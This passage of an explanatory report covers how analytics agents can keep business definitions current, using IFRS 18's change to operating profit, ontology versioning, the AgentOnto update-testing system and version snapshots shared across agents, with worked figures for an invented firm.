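| The definition | Finance decides that customers who pay for a year stay active all year | The definition and everything that depends on it | Recalculate them if people will compare them with new ones |
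| The data | The app stops recording logins from phones | The query or the data source | Correct them or mark them as unreliable |
| The organisation | The firm starts lending money to customers as a main business | Owners, scopes and any classification that depends on what the firm does | Record the date of the change and show its effect |
| An outside rule | The IASB defines operating profit | Whatever the new rule affects | Follow the rule's own transition terms |

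A sudden fall in a metric could come from any of the four. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asked OpenAI's agent why connector use had dropped in December. The agent traced the drop to a logging fault that began on 13 November 2025. The fault left the old records empty, so the company undercounted usage until it switched to a newer source. Nobody had changed the definition, so rewriting it would have been the wrong fix.

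A reorganisation can change how a rule applies to a company without changing the rule itself, because some rules depend on the company's activities. The Australian Accounting Standards Board (AASB) has issued AASB 18, Australia's equivalent of IFRS 18. Under the AASB's *Statement of profit or loss*, which contains its rules on the income statement, a company whose main business is lending to customers classifies some interest as operating that other companies classify as financing. If lending becomes a main business halfway through a year, the company must disclose the date of the change and show the affected amounts before and after it. An agent that applied one classification to the whole year would get the wrong total.

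### How IFRS 18 changes operating profit

The IASB's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* applies to annual periods beginning on or after 1 January 2027, and companies may adopt it earlier. It replaces IAS 1.

Companies must sort their income and expenses into five categories: operating, investing, financing, income taxes and discontinued operations. Operating is the residual category, so it contains everything that doesn't belong in the other four, and its total is operating profit. To calculate operating profit, an agent therefore has to rule out the other four categories for each item, rather than collect the items that look operational.

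Some companies currently include their share of the profits of associates (businesses they influence but don't control) in operating profit. IFRS 18 will move that share to the investing category, one of the changes described in ESMA's *Reshaping performance* (2026).

Suppose the invented firm reports under international standards and owns 30% of a smaller company. In 2026 it makes $160,000 from its own operations, and its share of the smaller company's profit is $40,000. Its operating profit is $200,000 by its old method and $160,000 under IFRS 18. Total profit is the same either way, because IFRS 18 changes how companies present their performance, not how they measure it.

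ESMA warns that the new figure may still affect loan conditions, managers' pay and, in some industries, whether a company can bid for a contract. If the firm's bank requires an operating profit of at least $180,000, the firm meets that condition with the old figure but not with the new one. Whether it has broken the loan agreement depends on whether the agreement uses the accounting rules in force when it was signed or the current ones. An agent that monitors the loan therefore needs the agreement's definition of operating profit as well as the IASB's.

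The firm may keep reporting the $200,000 to investors under another name. IFRS 18 lists operating profit plus the share of associates' profits as a subtotal, so the firm doesn't have to justify it as its own measure.

Stricter rules apply to profit figures that a company devises itself, which IFRS 18 calls management-defined performance measures. Suppose the firm also tells investors that its operations would have made $175,000 without the $15,000 it spent on moving offices. It must explain why the $175,000 figure is useful and how it was calculated, and reconcile it to the closest defined subtotal, here by adding the $15,000 to $160,000. It must also warn readers that other companies may use a similar label for something different. ESMA advises caution about introducing measures such as "adjusted operating profit" to offset the effects of IFRS 18, and thinks an explanation in words will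 sometimes be enough.

Even under an official definition, the same item can count as operating in one set of accounts and not in another. Suppose a manufacturer has a subsidiary whose main business is lending to customers. The interest the subsidiary pays on money borrowed to fund those loans is an operating expense in its own accounts, but can be a financing expense in the group's. An agent that simply added up the subsidiaries' operating profits could get the group's operating profit wrong.

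ESMA points out that the "investing" category in the income statement doesn't fully match the one in the cash flow statement, so the word has more than one meaning within the accounts. IFRS 18 doesn't define EBITDA, a popular measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and it doesn't fully specify what belongs in "cost of sales".

### Why an agent needs two dates

The invented firm publishes its 2026 accounts in March 2027. IFRS 18 is in force by then, but these accounts still follow IAS 1 because the year they cover began before 1 January 2027. When the firm publishes its 2027 accounts in March 2028, it has to restate the 2026 comparison figures under IFRS 18.

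| Where the figure appears | Published | Operating profit for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 accounts | March 2027 | $200,000 |
| 2027 accounts, for comparison | March 2028 | $160,000 |

Both figures are correct, so an agent has to choose the definition according to which set of accounts it is preparing. It would get the 2026 accounts wrong if it used the definition in force on the day it did the work, and the comparison wrong if it chose the definition by the year a figure covers.

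The transition rules also provide a way to check the agent's work. According to the accounting firm Grant Thornton, a company applying IFRS 18 for the first time must reconcile the old and new versions of every line in its income statement for the comparison periods. The agent's two figures for 2026 should differ by the $40,000 shown in the reconciliation.

A longer series of figures needs more care. Suppose operating profit for 2025 was $180,000 by the old method and the firm never restates it. A chart that put that figure beside the restated $160,000 would show an 11% fall, even though operating profit rose by 11% by the old method.

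Companies will also switch to IFRS 18 at different times. One whose financial year begins in July won't have to apply it until the year beginning on 1 July 2027. An agent comparing that company's operating profit for the first half of 2027 with the invented firm's could therefore be using two definitions of the term.

The date an authority adopts a rule can matter as much as the period the rule covers. The IASB issued IFRS 18 in April 2024, but the EU didn't adopt it until 13 February 2026, according to a notice from the German accounting body DRSC (2026). Listed companies in the EU have to use the standards as the EU has adopted them, so they couldn't apply IFRS 18 before that date, even though the IASB allowed early application.

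Suppose an agent at one of these companies calculated the operating profit for January 2026 at the start of February. The company will later restate that month, because its 2027 accounts must include restated figures for all of 2026. An agent that knew only which periods IFRS 18 covers might conclude that the original figure was a mistake. But the adoption date shows that the EU hadn't yet adopted the new rule when the first agent did the calculation.

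Database designers call a record that keeps both kinds of date "bitemporal". When an agent restates an earlier year, it can use the period of application to identify which figures to recalculate, and the adoption date to help explain why the old figures were different. Groupon corrected its 2010 revenue because the original figure broke the rule in force at the time, whereas the invented firm will restate 2026 without having made any error. An agent that stored only the latest figures and definitions couldn't tell these cases apart.

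An organisation can also change its own definitions retroactively. Suppose finance decides on 10 April that annual payers count as active from 1 March. If an agent treated them as inactive on 20 March, it was following the definition authorised at the time. The organisation may want to correct the result, but it shouldn't blame the agent.

An authority can also change a start date after announcing it. In January 2020, the IASB changed its rule on when a debt counts as long-term. It postponed the start date that July, then amended the rule again in October 2022, before the postponed date arrived. An agent that stored the original date in spring 2020 would have had the wrong date after July. The stored entry should include a link to its source so that the agent can check it again.

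### Keeping ontologies and mappings current

In a 2008 survey of research on ontology change, Giorgos Flouris and colleagues distinguished ontology evolution, which modifies an ontology when the subject or people's understanding of it changes, from ontology versioning, which keeps several versions and manages access to them. A company moving to IFRS 18 needs both, since its accounts for 2026 and 2027 require different definitions of operating profit.

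In 2002, Ljiljana Stojanovic and colleagues divided ontology evolution into six phases: noticing that a change is needed, expressing it precisely, working out its consequences, making it, passing it on to whatever depends on the ontology, and checking the result. If finance decides that annual payers stay active all year, editing the glossary entry completes only one phase. The firm also has to find everything that depends on the entry, such as the meaning of "inactive", the customer churn rate and the discount rule.

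Related research on mapping maintenance studies how to update the correspondences between two schemas or ontologies when one of them changes. In the early 2000s, Yannis Velegrakis, Renée Miller and Lucian Popa developed a method that finds the mappings a schema change affects and adapts only those. This works well for structural changes. If someone renames the "last_login" column, for example, all mappings that use the old name fail, and a program can find them.

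A change of meaning may leave no such trace. Suppose the product team's "active" column starts to cover logins in the last 60 days instead of 30. The column keeps its name and its "yes" and "no" values, so nothing fails. The monthly reconciliation could reveal the change, because the number of accounts that pay without logging in would suddenly drop from 360. The firm could set an alert for unusual changes in the differences the reconciliation finds.

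Listed companies in Europe will have a lot of mapping to do for IFRS 18, because they publish their accounts with machine-readable tags. ESMA is preparing a tag catalogue with separate entry points for IAS 1 and IFRS 18. Companies should retire any tags they created for subtotals that are now standard. They also have to revise the links from their other custom tags and update the tags for the comparison year.

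A program that matched tags by name would probably link a company's old "operating profit" tag to the new standard one. For the invented firm, the new tag would be right for the restated $160,000, which excludes the associate's profit, but wrong for the $200,000 in the 2026 accounts, which includes it.

### Testing a change before adopting it

An update to a definition can fix one answer and break others. In *AgentOnto*, a paper written for a 2027 conference, Pan, Zuo and colleagues argue that existing methods for revising ontologies do little to test how a change affects later analyses. Their system, also called AgentOnto, stores business entities and their relationships, metric definitions, and the links from both to the database. Each entry includes its sources and whether they confirm it.

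AgentOnto handles an update in five steps:

1. It receives confirmed feedback that identifies the faulty entry, the necessary change and the evidence for it.
2. It changes that entry in a proposed new version of the ontology.
3. It runs correction checks, which are requests whose answers should change.
4. It runs retention checks, which are requests whose answers should stay the same.
5. It adopts the new version if both sets of checks pass, and otherwise keeps the old one.

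If finance changed the rule for annual payers, a correction check could test whether a customer who paid for a year in November counts as active in December. A retention check could test whether a customer using a free trial is still not counted as active.

Pan and colleagues used the model GPT-5.6 Terra to test 22 updates to an ontology of air-quality data. They compared AgentOnto with three alternatives: leaving the ontology alone, adding the feedback to later prompts, and having a model write notes on the feedback for later use. There were 29 requests of each type.

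| Method | Problem corrected | Earlier correct answers preserved | Related requests answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 3.4% | 75.9% | 17.2% |
| Feedback in the prompt | 89.7% | 89.3% | 89.7% |
| Written memory | 89.7% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| AgentOnto | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AgentOnto's perfect score is encouraging, but each simpler method corrected the problem in 26 of the 29 requests (89.7%), only three fewer. The model was also inconsistent between runs. When it repeated the analysis with no update, it got seven of the 29 previously correct answers wrong. Some of the correct answers lost under the prompt and memory methods may therefore have nothing to do with the feedback.

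Another of their experiments suggests that how an agent uses an ontology matters a great deal, and that updating a definition achieves little if the agent can ignore it. The test had 606 requests about air quality and world development statistics. When a model received the ontology only as background for writing its queries, it handled 51.4% of requests correctly on average, and about half of the answers it returned were wrong. AgentOnto used the same ontology, but wrote a plan and checked it against the ontology before running a query. It handled 95.9% of requests correctly, and 5.5% of the answers it returned were wrong.

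When AgentOnto also had to build the ontology itself, its average accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 55.0% for the best competing method. A consumer manufacturer has since started using the system. It passed 20 of 24 test tasks there at first, and all 24 after an update added a missing rule for calculating market share across price segments.

These checks test whether a change has the intended effect, but not whether the person who made it had the authority to do so. If a product manager confirmed that "active" means "logged in", and no retention check covered discounts, the change could pass every check and AgentOnto could adopt it. To prevent this, the firm would need to require finance's approval for changes to finance's definitions, and let finance write the retention checks for those definitions.

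Each check also needs to specify which year's accounts it applies to. "Operating profit for 2026 is $200,000" should remain true of the 2026 accounts, but not of the 2026 figure shown for comparison in the 2027 accounts. A retention check that didn't specify the accounts could block a correct update.

### How quickly should an update reach every agent?

Patel and colleagues borrow three levels of consistency from database design. They present them as a research agenda and haven't tested them.

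| Level | How an update reaches agents | Suggested use | At the invented firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong consistency | Every agent gets the latest approved version before it acts | Regulatory reports and live dashboards | Published revenue and discounts |
| Eventual consistency | Updates spread in the background, so some agents use an old version for a while | Collaborative analysis | Draft charts of product use |
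| Query-triggered consistency | The system checks an entry again only when an agent uses it | Large stores with thousands of entries | Terms that agents rarely need |

Strong consistency is the safest choice for discounts, but it can slow agents down, because they have to wait if the central record of definitions is unavailable. OpenAI's agent works more like eventual consistency for much of its stored information. A daily process refreshes that information, so the agent could be up to a day behind, which is usually harmless for a draft chart.

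Query-triggered consistency saves work when agents rarely use most entries. If the firm had 5,000 definitions and checked them all every day, it would run 150,000 checks in a 30-day month. If it instead checked a definition only when an agent looked it up, and agents made 3,000 lookups that month, it would run 3,000 checks. But each lookup would take a little longer.

None of these levels of consistency makes a definition correct. Strong consistency would spread a mistaken definition to every agent at once. The latest version can also be correct but wrong for the task, as it would be for an agent preparing the 2026 accounts in March 2027. Agents need an up-to-date list of versions, with the purpose and dates of each, so that they can choose the one that fits the task.

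The firm also has to work out which stored entries a change affects. Patel and colleagues warn that changing one concept can invalidate entries that seem unrelated to it. For example, a note about win-back offers might depend on the meaning of "active customer" without containing the phrase. The firm could recheck entries one by one or have a model rewrite the whole store. Rechecking is cheaper for a large store but may miss hidden links, while rewriting suits a small store better. In the researchers' experiment, the longest set of notes covered 12 datasets and took 57 minutes and $9.60 to generate. At that rate, one complete rewrite for OpenAI's 70,000 datasets would cost about $56,000.

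### Stale and mistaken memories

An agent's memory can hold definitions that appear in no glossary. Xu and colleagues show the value of memory with a question about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator. OpenAI's agent took 1 minute and 22 seconds to answer it with memory, but was still working after 22 minutes without it.

A saved memory can be wrong from the start. If the marketing manager tells the agent that "inactive" means "not using the product" and saves this for everyone, the misreading spreads to other departments. The invented firm could let anyone save a personal memory but require the definition's owner to approve any memory shared with everyone.

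Other memories are right at first and then go out of date. After the logging fault at OpenAI, a note about which records to use for connectors would help an agent studying the affected weeks but could mislead one studying an earlier period, so the note should state the period it covers.

When stored information is stale, OpenAI's agent can query the live data, which would reveal a renamed column or an empty table. It wouldn't reveal that finance had changed its decision about annual payers, because that change might not alter any data. A stale memory can also be worse than none, since an agent with no answer has a reason to search. Sourati and colleagues found that strong models looked at the data less often when they already had a description of it.

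### When agents hold different versions

Agents working on the same task can each follow a definition correctly and still produce inconsistent results if they use different versions of it. Suppose one agent uses the old rule for annual payers to list the customers who should get a discount, and another uses the new rule to estimate the cost. If 80 annual payers are on the list but missing from the estimate, the campaign will go over budget.

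While testing a platform with several agents, Chethan noticed that nothing ensured they shared the same version of the definitions, so one agent could use version 1 of a factory's list of stations while another used version 2. Agents could also use different names for the same station, such as "S1" and "North Machining Area". Chethan didn't measure how often these differences caused errors.

The proposed remedy is to save each version of the definitions as a dated snapshot that nobody can alter. All the agents in a session use the same snapshot, and every result is labelled with its version number. An agent that later combines two results can check whether they were based on the same version.

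Keeping one version of a definition throughout a session works well for a short calculation, but in a campaign that runs for several days, it could leave agents using a definition that finance has already replaced. The firm could keep one version for each calculation but have the agent check for a newer one just before any action that is hard to undo. If finance has changed the definition, the agent would recalculate the list.

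Version numbers also make mistakes easier to clean up. If finance discovers that version 3 of "active customer" wrongly excluded annual payers, the firm can find every report and discount that used version 3 without searching through the others.
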